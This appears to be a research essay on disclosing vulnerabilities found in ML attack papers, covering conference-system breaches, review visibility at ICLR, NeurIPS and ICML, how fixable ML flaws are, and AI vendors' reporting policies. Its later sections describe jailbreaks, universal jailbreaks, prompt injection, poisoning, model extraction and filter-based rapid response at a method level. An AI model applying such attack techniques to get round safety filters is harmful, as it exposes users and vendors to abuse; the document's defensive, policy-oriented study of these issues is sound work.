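The chairs' statement addresses stolen ideas but doesn't mention vendors, who most urgently need to know when a stolen paper describes an unfixed flaw. CCS appears to set no deadline for telling vendors about flaws, so some authors may not have done so when the attacker took their papers. Those authors should report the flaw immediately and explain that someone else may already have the details. Authors who have already agreed on a disclosure window with the vendor may need to shorten it, since users could be under attack while the authors and vendor are still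 keeping the flaw secret.

HotCRP had other weaknesses. On the day of the breach, two researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, privately reported a flaw, present since April 2024, that could let an attacker run code on the server. vuln.today's *Hotcrp*, a page in a vulnerability database, describes two more. One let an uploaded document run a program in the browser of anyone who opened it, using that person's access to the site. The other, present since 2017, let logged-in users identify the author of an anonymous review by guessing usernames in a search. Kohler fixed the API flaw and the server flaw, and the database lists patches for the other two.

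### The OpenReview breach

The OpenReview breach exposed people's identities rather than hidden papers. According to ICLR's timeline, at 10:09 on 27 November 2025 someone told the organisers about a flaw in OpenReview's API that revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. An hour after that, ICLR learned that a dataset with details of 10,000 submissions was already circulating. The next morning, the organisers found that someone had posted public comments on 600 papers, naming their reviewers.

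ICLR said that over 10,000 papers were affected, or 45% of the conference. That implies a total of more than 22,000, but ICLR later counted 19,525 valid submissions, so the 45% is probably based on a total that included papers left out of the final count. ICLR later wrote that the flaw had appeared about three weeks before the data was stolen, at the start of the rebuttal phase. It had also received reports that people may have been using the flaw since 11 November, 16 days before OpenReview fixed it.

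The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided that this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. They took these steps instead:

- They froze the discussion between authors and reviewers.
- They restored all reviews and scores to their state at the start of the discussion, in case anyone had already put pressure on a reviewer.
- They gave each paper a new area chair and extended the time for recommendations to 6 January.
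- They banned the person who had shared the names, and rejected papers by authors or reviewers who tried to collude.

ICLR later found that acceptances had followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, which suggests that the reset worked. Restoring old scores would not help with a leaked vulnerability, because an attacker who had learned the technique would still know it. Giving a confidential paper to a new area chair would also add another reader.

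Leaked reviewer names can still endanger confidential papers, because a list of reviewers by paper shows who has a copy of each attack. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* says that the breach affected many conferences. ICLR found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. Those reviewers felt pressed to change their scores, but someone could use the same methods to obtain a paper.

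NeurIPS threatened anyone who exploited or shared the leaked information with bans and referral to their institutions. ACL, which runs conferences on language technology, warned of suspended OpenReview accounts and multi-year bans. These threats work only on people who want to remain in the research community, so they would not deter a criminal looking for an unfixed flaw.

### How the chance of a leak grows with the number of readers

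ICLR 2026 had 18,054 reviewers, almost fifty times as many as the S&P 2027 committee. They wrote 76,139 reviews, about four for each of the 19,525 valid submissions. IEEE gives no submission count in its call for papers. CCS had at least 500 submissions, since that many papers were stolen from it before the deadline.

A larger pool makes it harder for the organisers to know who their reviewers are. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes dishonest researchers who exploited weak identity checks to create fraudulent reviewer profiles. They wanted to manipulate the evaluation of papers, but a fake reviewer can also read the papers assigned to them. According to the NeurIPS handbook, OpenReview automatically activates new profiles that have an institutional email address, but can take up to two weeks to check those without one. Smaller conferences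 are at risk too, since CCS also recruited committee members through a public nomination form two days before the HotCRP breach.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each of *n* readers independently has probability *p* of leaking a given paper, the probability that nobody leaks it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The leak rates in the table are invented, because there seems to be no published figure for how often reviewers leak papers.

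| Readers of one paper | Leak rate of 1 in 1,000 (invented) | Leak rate of 1 in 10,000 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as at ICLR on average | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 8, with several chairs and external reviewers | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 380, if the whole S&P committee could read it | 32% | 3.7% |
| 18,054, if every ICLR reviewer could read it | over 99.9% | 84% |

When only a few people can read a paper, doubling their number roughly doubles the risk of a leak. The size of the conference hardly affects that risk if only the assigned reviewers can open the paper. An ML conference that kept submissions confidential and assigned four reviewers to each paper would therefore put each paper at about the same risk as a small security conference that did the same, if its reviewers were equally trustworthy.

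A larger conference does face a higher chance that at least one paper leaks. If it received 100 papers on unfixed vulnerabilities, each with four different readers, it would have 400 opportunities for a leak. At the higher invented rate, the chance of at least one of those papers leaking would be 33%. Organisers can reduce the number of readers, for example with a restricted review track (discussed in a later section).

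The assumption that leaks are independent is doubtful. One careless reviewer may paste every assigned paper into the same chatbot, and people who work for the same vendor may have the same reasons to leak. For a given average leak rate, this correlation makes it less likely that at least one paper leaks, but more likely that several leak together.

A flaw in the submission system can expose hundreds of papers, however few reviewers each one has. If reviewers leaked papers at the higher invented rate and each paper had four readers, a conference would have to review about 125,000 papers to lose as many as the HotCRP attacker took in one morning.

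## When machine-learning venues make submissions public

ICLR publishes its submissions, so the public can read an attack paper while it is under review. NeurIPS and ICML use the same software, OpenReview, but keep submissions confidential. Each venue's organisers choose who can read what and when.

### How OpenReview controls access

OpenReview stores every submission, review and comment as a separate record called a note. Each note has a list of readers, the groups that can retrieve it, according to OpenReview's *Introduction to Notes*. A submission's list might contain the chairs, the assigned reviewers and the authors, or just "everyone". People outside the listed groups can't see the note on the website or get it through the API.

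Parts of a note, such as the authors' names or the PDF, can have their own, narrower lists of readers, which lets reviewers read a paper without learning who wrote it. Any part without its own list is visible to everyone who can read the note, so if a venue published an attack paper and hid only the PDF, the public could still read the title and abstract.

Organisers usually set the readers for all submissions at once. The guide *How to Change Who can Access Submissions After the Deadline* gives them four options:

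- the program chairs and each paper's own authors;
- the reviewers and area chairs assigned to each paper;
- all reviewers and area chairs;
- everyone, which makes the submissions public.

OpenReview does not make submissions public by default. According to *How to Make Submissions Available Before the Submission Deadline*, OpenReview lets all reviewers and area chairs see every submission thirty minutes after the deadline, without its PDF or authors' names, so that reviewers can bid on papers. At a conference the size of ICLR, about 18,000 people would still see the title and abstract of an attack paper. ICLR deletes placeholder abstracts, so authors can't avoid this by leaving the abstract blank, though they could leave out the product's name.

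### Whether chairs can hide one paper

Chairs can hide a single paper at a venue that publishes the rest. *How to manually change the readers of a note*, a guide in OpenReview's documentation as of November 2025, tells organisers to look up the note and post an edit with a new list of readers. One of its examples restricts a submission to its authors and the program chairs. The current documentation still describes a separate list of readers for each note, so this should still work.

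The chairs have to restrict the paper before the venue publishes its submissions, however, because a later change doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. According to OpenReview's *Post Submission Stage*, using the bulk setting again changes the readers of all submissions. Doing so after restricting the paper would presumably make it public.

Reviews are a further complication because they are separate notes from the paper and usually summarise the attack. According to *How to release reviews*, one visibility setting covers all reviews, so if the chairs make reviews public, OpenReview also sets the readers of a hidden paper's reviews to "everyone". The guide includes a warning that a hidden paper's authors then see no reviews. This suggests that outsiders can't see them either, but the guide doesn't confirm it. Chairs should ask OpenReview's support staff, who handle requests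 to treat some reviews differently.

According to *Fields*, the software also has a list of people who may not read a note even if they belong to a permitted group. Chairs could use this list to keep a vendor's employees from reading a paper about the vendor's product. The usual conflict-of-interest rules don't ensure this.

### What the venues publish

The table compares the ICLR 2027 guidelines, the NeurIPS 2026 handbook and the ICML 2026 peer-review rules. The ICML entry for reviews instead comes from a less reliable source, a forum post by lelecao in *ICML25* about the 2025 conference.

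| | ICLR | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers under review | Public by the time reviews come out | Confidential | Confidential |
| Reviews | Public during the discussion | Public after the decision, for accepted papers | Public eventually, for accepted papers (2025) |
| Rejected papers | Public, with authors' names | Public only if the authors choose this within two weeks | Confidential, with no stated end |
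| Withdrawn papers | Public, with authors' names | Not included in the rule on public posting | Confidential, with no stated end |

The effect of rejection on the vendor therefore depends on the venue. At NeurIPS, authors whose disclosure window is still open can keep the attack private by letting the two weeks pass. At ICLR, rejection gives the vendor no extra time because the paper is already public.

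Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* counts 8,418 rejected and 5,134 withdrawn papers among 19,814 submissions. Together they make up 68% of the total, and ICLR's policy lets the public read them all.

### The dates for ICLR 2027

The ICLR 2027 call for papers lists a submission deadline of 25 September 2026, with reviews released on 5 November and decisions on 16 December. The author guidelines list earlier dates for all three, but the ICLR home page matches the call on the deadline and the release of reviews.

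The call doesn't include the exact day submissions become public, but it is 5 November at the latest. ICLR releases reviews publicly that day, and OpenReview requires organisers to publish the submissions first. The guidelines also include a release of submissions and reviews after the decisions, but this probably refers to the versions with authors' names.

Submissions may well become public before the reviews do. *ICLR 26*, a copy of OpenReview data from the previous conference, lists one paper as public from 8 October 2025, two weeks after the ICLR deadline of 24 September and 34 days before reviews were due. This is weak evidence, because it concerns a single paper and organisers can set that date by hand. But organisers usually publish all submissions together, so the others probably appeared on the same day. If ICLR follows the same timetable for 2027, submissions will become public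 around 9 October 2026.

To work out when authors must tell the vendor, let *W* be the length of the disclosure window and *D* the number of days from the submission deadline to publication. The report has to reach the vendor *W* − *D* days before the deadline. For a 90-day window, the dates are as follows:

| Paper becomes public | *D* | Latest date to tell the vendor | Days before the deadline |
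|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2026, on last year's timing | 14 | 11 July | 76 |
| 5 November 2026, with the reviews | 41 | 7 August | 49 |
| 16 December 2026, if ICLR held the paper until the decision | 82 | 17 September | 8 |

Authors therefore had to report the flaw at least 49 days before the deadline, and 76 days would have been safer. Many would still have been running experiments then. Even with a 45-day window, they would have had to report it by 21 September for the later publication date, or by 25 August for the earlier one.

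If authors told the vendor about a vulnerability only on the day they submitted to ICLR, the vendor would have between 14 and 41 days before the paper became public. At S&P, it would have more than four months. ICLR could close most of the gap by keeping these papers private until the decision, which would give the vendor 82 days.

### New results during the discussion

ICLR's discussion period creates another risk. From 5 to 18 November, authors can answer reviewers and upload revised papers, normally in public. If a reviewer's question leads them to discover that a second vendor is affected, and they say so in a public comment, that vendor gets no private notice.

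OpenReview lets people restrict a comment to reviewers and chairs, so the authors can report the result confidentially while they contact the second vendor. They would also have to leave the result out of the revised paper until that vendor's disclosure window ends.

At NeurIPS, authors can include new results in their responses too, but only the committee can read the responses at first. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, it publishes the discussion. A detail that authors remove from the final paper may therefore still be public in their rebuttal.

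### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

ICLR deletes a paper from OpenReview if its authors withdraw it before the submission deadline. After the deadline, ICLR keeps a withdrawn paper in a public section of the site and immediately reveals the authors' names. Authors cannot delete or change it.

Withdrawing a paper may make an attack public sooner. Suppose the vendor asks for more time on 30 September, after the deadline but before submissions appear. If the authors withdraw that day and ICLR applies the policy as written, the paper becomes public at once, about nine days before it would have appeared on last year's timetable. They would do better to leave it in review and ask the chairs privately to restrict its readers. The chairs could refuse, since neither the withdrawal policy nor the description of the review process provides for such an exception.

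ICLR describes its submissions as archival, which is a policy choice rather than a software limit. OpenReview supports reversible deletion, and its reader lists could hide a withdrawn paper for a few months and then show it again.

Withdrawing a paper from ICLR ends its review there, and the authors can then submit it to another conference. Even if that conference keeps submissions confidential, the attack can't be made secret again, and the vendor still has to treat it as public.

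### What the venues ask of authors

NeurIPS has the clearest rule of the three conferences. In its Code of Ethics, it tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". It sets no deadline for the report and no minimum time before publication. This leaves the timing to the vendor, whose procedures may be unsuitable or may not exist (a later section covers these problems).

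It is unclear how binding the rule is. NeurIPS writes that authors "should" follow it and lists it among proposed ways to reduce harm. But under the 2026 handbook, penalties for violating the Code include revoking a paper's publication status, and NeurIPS may investigate even after the conference.

The same list can also have the opposite effect, because it calls for enough information to reproduce the results, which for an attack paper may be enough to repeat the attack. Authors can meet this requirement with a description instead of working code. Withholding the code would slow down an unskilled attacker more than an expert.

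Ethics reviewers become involved only if a reviewer or area chair flags the paper as a possible violation of the Code. They write comments, the authors can respond, and the ordinary reviewers take both into account. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases. The process doesn't require anyone to check, before the decision, that the vendor has received a report.

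ICML's *Publication Ethics* rules for 2025 ask authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly connected with their methods and to explain their decisions. The rules encourage authors to suggest ways of reducing those risks, but do not require them to tell a vendor about a vulnerability. Reviewers can flag a paper under "Privacy and Security", but the example given there is about personal information in datasets, not attacks on a product. ICML adapted its rules from the NeurIPS guidelines and refers authors to those guidelines for a fuller discussion.

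ICML also has a legal compliance category that mentions terms of use. A reviewer might flag researchers for testing an attack in breach of a commercial model's terms, without anyone asking whether they reported the vulnerability.

ICLR requires all authors to acknowledge its Code of Ethics when they submit. The 2027 guidelines recommend an ethics statement of up to one page for papers that raise concerns, such as potentially harmful methods or security issues. ICLR encourages reviewers to raise possible violations, and asks authors who see one during the discussion to privately message their area chair. Private reporting is sensible for vulnerabilities because a public warning could draw attention to the attack.

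None of these documents sets a deadline for authors to tell the vendor. This matters most at ICLR, because if reviewers notice only after submissions are public that the vendor hasn't been told, it has already lost its head start. S&P can wait until the rebuttal to insist that authors report the vulnerability to the vendor, because its submissions are still confidential then.

### Preprints and code

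Authors can end a disclosure window themselves by making their work public, whatever the venue does. ICLR and NeurIPS both let authors post preprints during review and present the work at workshops that don't publish proceedings.

NeurIPS has good reasons for allowing preprints, since it wants authors to establish the date of their work and share it promptly. It may treat aggressive advertising during review as a violation, but this rule protects the authors' anonymity. An attacker can still learn about a vulnerability from a preprint posted without publicity.

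Researchers may also post early because they fear that another group will publish first. Conference rules give those who wait for a vendor some protection in peer review. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally treated papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous and would not reject a submission because of a comparison with them. ICML treats work from the two months before its deadline in much the same way. These periods may not cover a full 90-day disclosure window, however, and researchers who wait may still lose the public credit for being first.

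Code needs separate attention because it can turn a technique into a usable attack. NeurIPS expects accepted papers to provide links to their code for other researchers. ICLR makes code public with the paper if authors upload it as supplementary material or link to it in the submission.

ICLR also lets authors share code privately. Once the discussion forums open, they can link to an anonymous repository in a comment that only reviewers and chairs can read. This lets reviewers test the attack without giving the public a working copy. The private link doesn't help if the paper itself contains the successful prompts or enough detail to rebuild the code. Authors also have to make sure nobody else can find the repository.

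### Why ICLR publishes its submissions

The main argument for open review is that it makes authors and reviewers more accountable. In a post about its 2027 policies, ICLR argued that authors who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their names to it publicly, whether or not it is accepted. Reviewers remain anonymous, although the OpenReview breach showed that their identities can be exposed.

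Open review also lets people outside the committee contribute. At ICLR, anyone with an OpenReview account can comment on a paper under their own name. For an attack paper, commenters could include engineers at the affected company who know why the attack works or can show that the authors misunderstood the product. Users of the product also learn about the danger earlier.

The best evidence for open review comes from ICLR 2026, where people outside the organising team found signs during the discussion period that reviewers had used language models carelessly. Some ran large-scale analyses. ICLR thanked them and credited its policy of making reviews and discussions public with letting the community see problems that are visible only at scale. The organisers said they had expected such problems. They planned to reject papers whose authors had posted very poor reviews.

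This is the organisers' own account, and ICLR doesn't say how many of the faulty reviews outsiders found first. Still, if the reviews had been confidential, outsiders couldn't have done the same analysis while there was time to act on it. If the reviews had been published after the decisions, the research would have been possible, but too late for the corrections.

The evidence that publicity discourages poor submissions is weaker. ICLR has always revealed authors' names at the end of the process, yet Paper Copilot counts 907 papers that the 2026 conference rejected without full review. The ICLR chairs attributed the high rate of these rejections partly to their checks for invented references. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, or to one if nobody on the paper has the publication record needed to review. Publicity may have kept some poor papers away, but it clearly didn't deter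 enough of them.

Not all of these benefits depend on publishing every paper during review. ICLR reveals authors' names after the decisions, or earlier if they withdraw the paper, so holding back an attack paper until December would mostly preserve the incentive for authors. If the chairs had hidden, say, 100 of the 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, outsiders could still have searched the reviews of more than 99% of the papers.

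The larger loss would be public scrutiny of the hidden papers. Three or four reviewers may not have access to the affected system, so a mistaken claim about a widely used product could go uncorrected until the acceptance decision. The vendor could correct the mistake privately if the authors had told it about the attack, but it also has an interest in disputing true findings.

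## Which machine-learning vulnerabilities can be fixed within a window

A disclosure window protects users only if somebody can act before it ends. A flaw in a trained model may be impossible to patch, and researchers disagree about how much a vendor can do.

### What counts as a fix

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix from a mitigation. A fix removes the vulnerability, either because the vendor patches the faulty code or because the owner retires the system. A mitigation leaves the vulnerability in place but reduces its impact, for example by filtering what reaches the program.

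Patches take time even for ordinary software. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to vendors, gives them 120 days. *SoK* (2026), a study of language models in vulnerability research, includes a sample of 1,417 of the initiative's advisories. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors may work to the deadline, so a patch doesn't necessarily need this long, but a vendor used to 120 days could easily miss a 90-day window. Vendors can also get more reports than they can handle. Patch the Planet, a programme that sends reports in bulk, reported 2,118 flaws, of which only 24% had a fix.

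The software around ML models seems about as fixable as other software. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) covers flaws in the packages that language-model projects rely on. Developers fixed 68.9% of these flaws before disclosure and another 28% afterwards, with a median fix time of 25 days.

Vulnerabilities in programs with a language model in the loop may take more work to fix. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that correct patches for them changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws in language-model software. A maintainer can still manage a patch of that size in a few weeks.

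### What a vendor can change in an ML system

Changing the interface is often the quickest measure. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe a flaw in a system from the email security company Proofpoint. Outsiders who collected enough examples and the scores the system gave them could build a copy of the model and exploit it. The mitigation limited the information available through the interface. Customers who used that information lose it, and any copies already made still work.

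Changing an interface may also solve only part of the problem. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that someone watching the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can often identify the topic of the conversation from the size and timing of the data. They tested 28 models from major providers, and the attack was close to perfect for 17 of them in their main test. They also tested three ways providers can disguise the traffic, such as adding random padding or sending words in groups, and each weakened the attack without stopping it. They told providers in June 2025. Some made changes between August and October, and some declined or never answered.

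A vendor can also put a filter in front of the model to block suspicious requests, or behind it to check the answers. This is much faster than changing the model, but the filter needs extra computing and blocks some harmless requests by mistake. The model itself is unchanged, so an attack the filter misses will still work.

Retraining a model is the closest thing to patching it, but it can be expensive and may not work. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) describe a competition to make image classifiers resist small, deliberate changes to a picture. The winning entry required additional training on over a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. It still misclassified altered images more than half the time. They also note that OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but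 decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

Retraining can create new weaknesses too. Lohn and Hoffman describe a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from a classifier but easier to make the classifier detect a tank where there is none. Still, retraining sometimes works. Apple fixed a vulnerability in Face ID, its face-recognition lock, by improving its models, but the company has released no details.

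The last resort is to withdraw the model. This works immediately if the vendor hosts it, but every customer loses the service. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak related to cyberattacks. Vendors are unlikely to withdraw models often by choice. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of industry, academic and government experts, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) expect that developers who can't fully patch a model will be more likely to leave it online with a known vulnerability. They also warn that removing one model from a larger system can have effects that are hard to predict.

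### One system or many

How a window works also depends on how many vendors have to act. The table sorts vulnerabilities by whether a vendor can act without changing the model and by how many systems they affect.

| | One system | Many systems |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor can close or reduce the weakness without changing the model | The scores from Proofpoint's system help outsiders copy its model | Chatbot traffic reveals the topic of a conversation |
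| The weakness stays in the model | One company's language model has memorised personal data | Classifiers built with a standard training method misjudge altered inputs, and so do open-weight copies |

The Proofpoint flaw suits ordinary coordinated disclosure because one company can act on the report. The chatbot traffic flaw affects several providers, which all need the report at about the same time. If one announces its countermeasure early, attackers learn where to look while the others are still exposed. A provider that never answers should not be able to delay publication indefinitely, so some users may be unprotected when the paper appears.

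*Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) mentions a text string that made a language model repeat sensitive training data it had memorised. The vendor can stop this attack within a disclosure window by blocking the string. But the data remain in the model's parameters until the vendor retrains it, and someone may find another way to extract them.

A disclosure window may serve no purpose when a whole class of models shares a weakness, because even the affected companies that researchers can find may be unable to fix it.

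### If ML flaws had CVE identifiers

In a thought experiment, Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, asked what would happen if ML flaws received CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for software vulnerabilities. Much of the security industry organises its work around these numbers. For example, when US federal agencies have to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take that to mean the ones with a CVE identifier.

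In one version of the experiment, the identifier belongs to an algorithm. The example is gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. CERT/CC had already published a note saying that attackers can make classifiers trained this way misjudge inputs. Spring and colleagues followed the flaw from discovery to response and ran into several problems:

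- The usual severity score assumes a reasonable worst case. As the algorithm might be steering a car, the flaw scores 10 out of 10, and so might many others.
- Nobody owns gradient descent, so there is no vendor to tell.
- Scanning tools can't find the affected products, because companies rarely reveal which algorithms they use.
- There is no known secure way to train a model with the method, so the entry would stay open indefinitely.

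The weakness seemed to qualify for an identifier under a literal reading of the CVE rules, but several people at CERT/CC thought it belonged in a list of general weaknesses instead. One of their reasons was that many organisations have a policy of promptly fixing everything with an identifier, and they would be unable to do that for this weakness.

The other version assigns the identifier to a particular trained model. Spring and colleagues used the example of a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two person-detection systems. This version is more manageable, because a model is a product with versions, and security teams can get specific advice. A site could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. But one algorithm can produce many models. At the time, all trained models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defences, so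 every released model would have had an open entry.

In both versions, Spring and colleagues considered a conflict over when to disclose almost certain, but did not predict how it would end. Security researchers usually tell the vendor first, whereas ML researchers worked under what they called a "zero notification paradigm", publishing without warning anyone who developed or used the algorithm. If someone posted an attack on a widely used product and it received an identifier overnight, the security teams responsible for the product would have had no time to prepare. Spring and colleagues were also unsure whether academics, who are under pressure to publish quickly, would be willing to wait.

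The identifiers have remained rare. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted two for ML systems, one of them for the Proofpoint flaw. Conflict over the timing of disclosure arose anyway, once researchers began attacking commercial products. S&P and ICLR, for example, now differ on whether authors must tell the vendor.

### Why the usual process fits poorly

ML models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, so Cattell and colleagues treat many ML flaws as statistical rather than as bugs that are either present or absent. If a spam filter misses one message, the vendor may just add it to the training data, but an easy, repeatable way around the filter may require the vendor to change how the product works. In less clear cases, the vendor can reject a report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check.

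They propose an independent panel to settle disputes and a public document in which the vendor describes what the model is for and which known issues it won't or can't resolve in the next year. Authors could use this document to decide whether to wait, since there is little point in giving a vendor 90 days to fix something it has said it won't fix within a year. A vendor could abuse the arrangement by listing every embarrassing flaw, though users could then learn about those flaws from the list.

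A fixed flaw can also return in a later version of a model, so Cattell and colleagues recommend retesting for it periodically. Users of a hosted model usually can't tell which version they have, and once the vendor has changed it, nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw. A peer reviewer who tries the attack after a successful fix will see it fail, so authors who disclose early should keep dated records of their results.

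Bieringer and colleagues, whose group includes people from IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, take a stronger position. They argue that any attempt to adapt existing reporting methods to AI security is doomed to fail, for reasons such as these:

- Most weaknesses are already known and affect nearly all models, so the useful information is which ones attackers exploit in practice.
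- An attack may consist of a single input, and there can be hundreds of methods for producing such inputs, which could lead to far more reports than software bugs do.
- Defences for large models are immature, so it may be difficult even to recommend a mitigation.
- Companies keep their models and data secret, which makes it hard for others to verify a report.

They consider it an open question how responsible disclosure should work for AI. They suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so vendors can use them in the next round of improvements. This would suit vendors that retrain regularly, but it doesn't help a researcher with a single paper decide when to publish it. "Doomed to fail" also seems too pessimistic, since McDonald and Bar Or used ordinary coordinated disclosure and got several competing providers to act.

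Lohn and Hoffman would keep disclosure but extend it to users and their security teams, who have to make more of the decisions if vendors can't secure their models. A phone owner, for example, can turn off face unlock whatever the manufacturer does. Some models also adapt to each user, so one person's phone may be vulnerable when another's isn't, and a single patch may not suit everyone. On this view, a long private window can do harm when the vendor has no fix, because users who could protect themselves don't learn of the risk. Carlini's rule that researchers should publish sooner when a flaw is harder to patch rests on similar reasoning.

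Their advice on attack code has held up less well. In 2022, they recommended that researchers give more priority to publishing working examples, partly because attacks on ML were unreliable outside the laboratory. An attack on a camera, for example, might fail if the light changed. Jailbreaks don't depend on such conditions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members to use them. A working jailbreak can now be as useful to an attacker as it is to a defender testing a system.

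### The dispute over jailbreaks

Companies disagree about whether jailbreaks belong in a disclosure programme. Google says such programmes are the wrong solution because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, disagree. They say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

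The claim about whole classes has experimental support. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested three language models, each protected by a filter that checked incoming requests. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model then generated many similar examples, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and on harmless requests.

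On average, this cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by 99.6%, and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

This result is a good argument for telling the vendor privately before publishing, because a researcher's report can supply the one example the vendor needs. However, it came from a laboratory benchmark, and a company would have to test a new filter before using it on a live product. Peng and colleagues also chose the variants, whereas a real attacker could study the new filter and keep trying. They note that people have publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release.

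Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own evidence is mixed. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. The jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public. With so many available, a vendor could fix every one that researchers report and still have a model that is easy to jailbreak. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, update on their own timetable and don't promise to act. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent body to publish how long each model's fixes take, which would make it easier to judge whether companies "usually" fix jailbreaks.

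Part of the disagreement is about what a fix means. Building a model that refuses harmful requests however people phrase them may well take years, as Google's statement suggests. Blocking a reported jailbreak is a much smaller task, and a disclosure window only has to give the vendor time to prepare for the attack in the paper. A company that hosts its model and already runs a filter can probably do this in many cases. Publication may still help readers find new jailbreaks, but a longer window wouldn't prevent that.

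### Open-weight models

The vendor of an open-weight model has fewer options, because it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. It can release a corrected version, but no one has to install it, and anyone running a copy can leave out any filter the vendor supplies.

The number of copies also makes a fix hard to distribute. In 2020, Spring and colleagues gave an example involving two person-detection models. One had been available since 2016. The other had spread from its original release into several programming frameworks, and they considered just tracking the versions a substantial task. Developers also adapt open-weight models for new purposes. Bieringer and colleagues mention medical applications built on Meta's Llama models, where a weakness could have different consequences than in the original. Musser and colleagues warn that attacks and mitigations may not carry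 over from one adapted version to another.

Whether a window is still useful depends on who is in danger. Suppose a hospital runs an assistant based on an open-weight model, and an attacker can make the assistant reveal patient records. The hospital can restrict access, add a filter or install a corrected model, so an early warning could protect patients. But it is difficult to warn every such organisation without making the attack public.

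If the danger is that people will jailbreak their own copies of a model to get harmful information, no warning can help, because the person running the model is the attacker and has no reason to install a fix. The vendor can use the report to improve its next release, which may be months away, but the old copies will still be available. A 90-day delay would keep the technique from some people for that time without making the existing copies any safer.

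An attack developed on an open-weight model sometimes works on hosted models that the attacker can't inspect. A paper that tests only open-weight models may therefore still affect a company that could add a filter to its hosted model if it had some notice.

### Attacks on research models

Many papers on attacks don't involve a product. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending ML at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real ML systems. The share is probably higher now that any researcher can test a commercial chatbot, and ML conferences may differ from security conferences. But a rule requiring researchers to name a vendor for every attack paper would not have suited most of this work.

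If the authors trained the model themselves, they have nobody to notify about it. They still have to ask whether any product has the same weakness, and they may not be able to tell from the experiment. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that a model is only one component of a deployed system. Another component may stop an attacker who fools the model. But some attacks that researchers develop on a substitute model also work on the real one.

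The best way to find out whether an attack works on a product is to test it before submitting the paper, where this is legal and safe. If it works, the authors can notify the vendor, and the disclosure window can start early instead of when a reviewer asks for the test. If the authors can't get access to a product, they can write to companies known to use the same method. If they don't know of any such company, holding back the paper protects no one, and publishing it may be the only way to warn those affected.

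## Who receives a report about an AI system

A conference can require authors to notify a vendor only if the vendor accepts reports. Many companies that sell AI products don't, and some of the largest model developers turn away reports of jailbreaks, a common subject of ML attack papers.

### How many AI vendors accept reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, including foundation models and data science platforms. For each company, they searched bug bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, in which websites explain how to report a flaw. They then checked the company's own site. Their data run to August 2025 and so exclude some newer programmes.

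Of the vendors studied, 96, or 36%, had no apparent way to report a vulnerability. Another 21 gave only a contact address or similar channel. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a disclosure policy without payment. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of data science and ML platforms. Researchers can therefore usually find where to report a flaw in a well-known chatbot, but often can't for the tools used to build models.

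Only 48 vendors mentioned AI in their policies. The table shows how often those policies included or excluded some common problems. Prompt injection means planting text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and a hallucination is a false statement a model makes up.

| Problem | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
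| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

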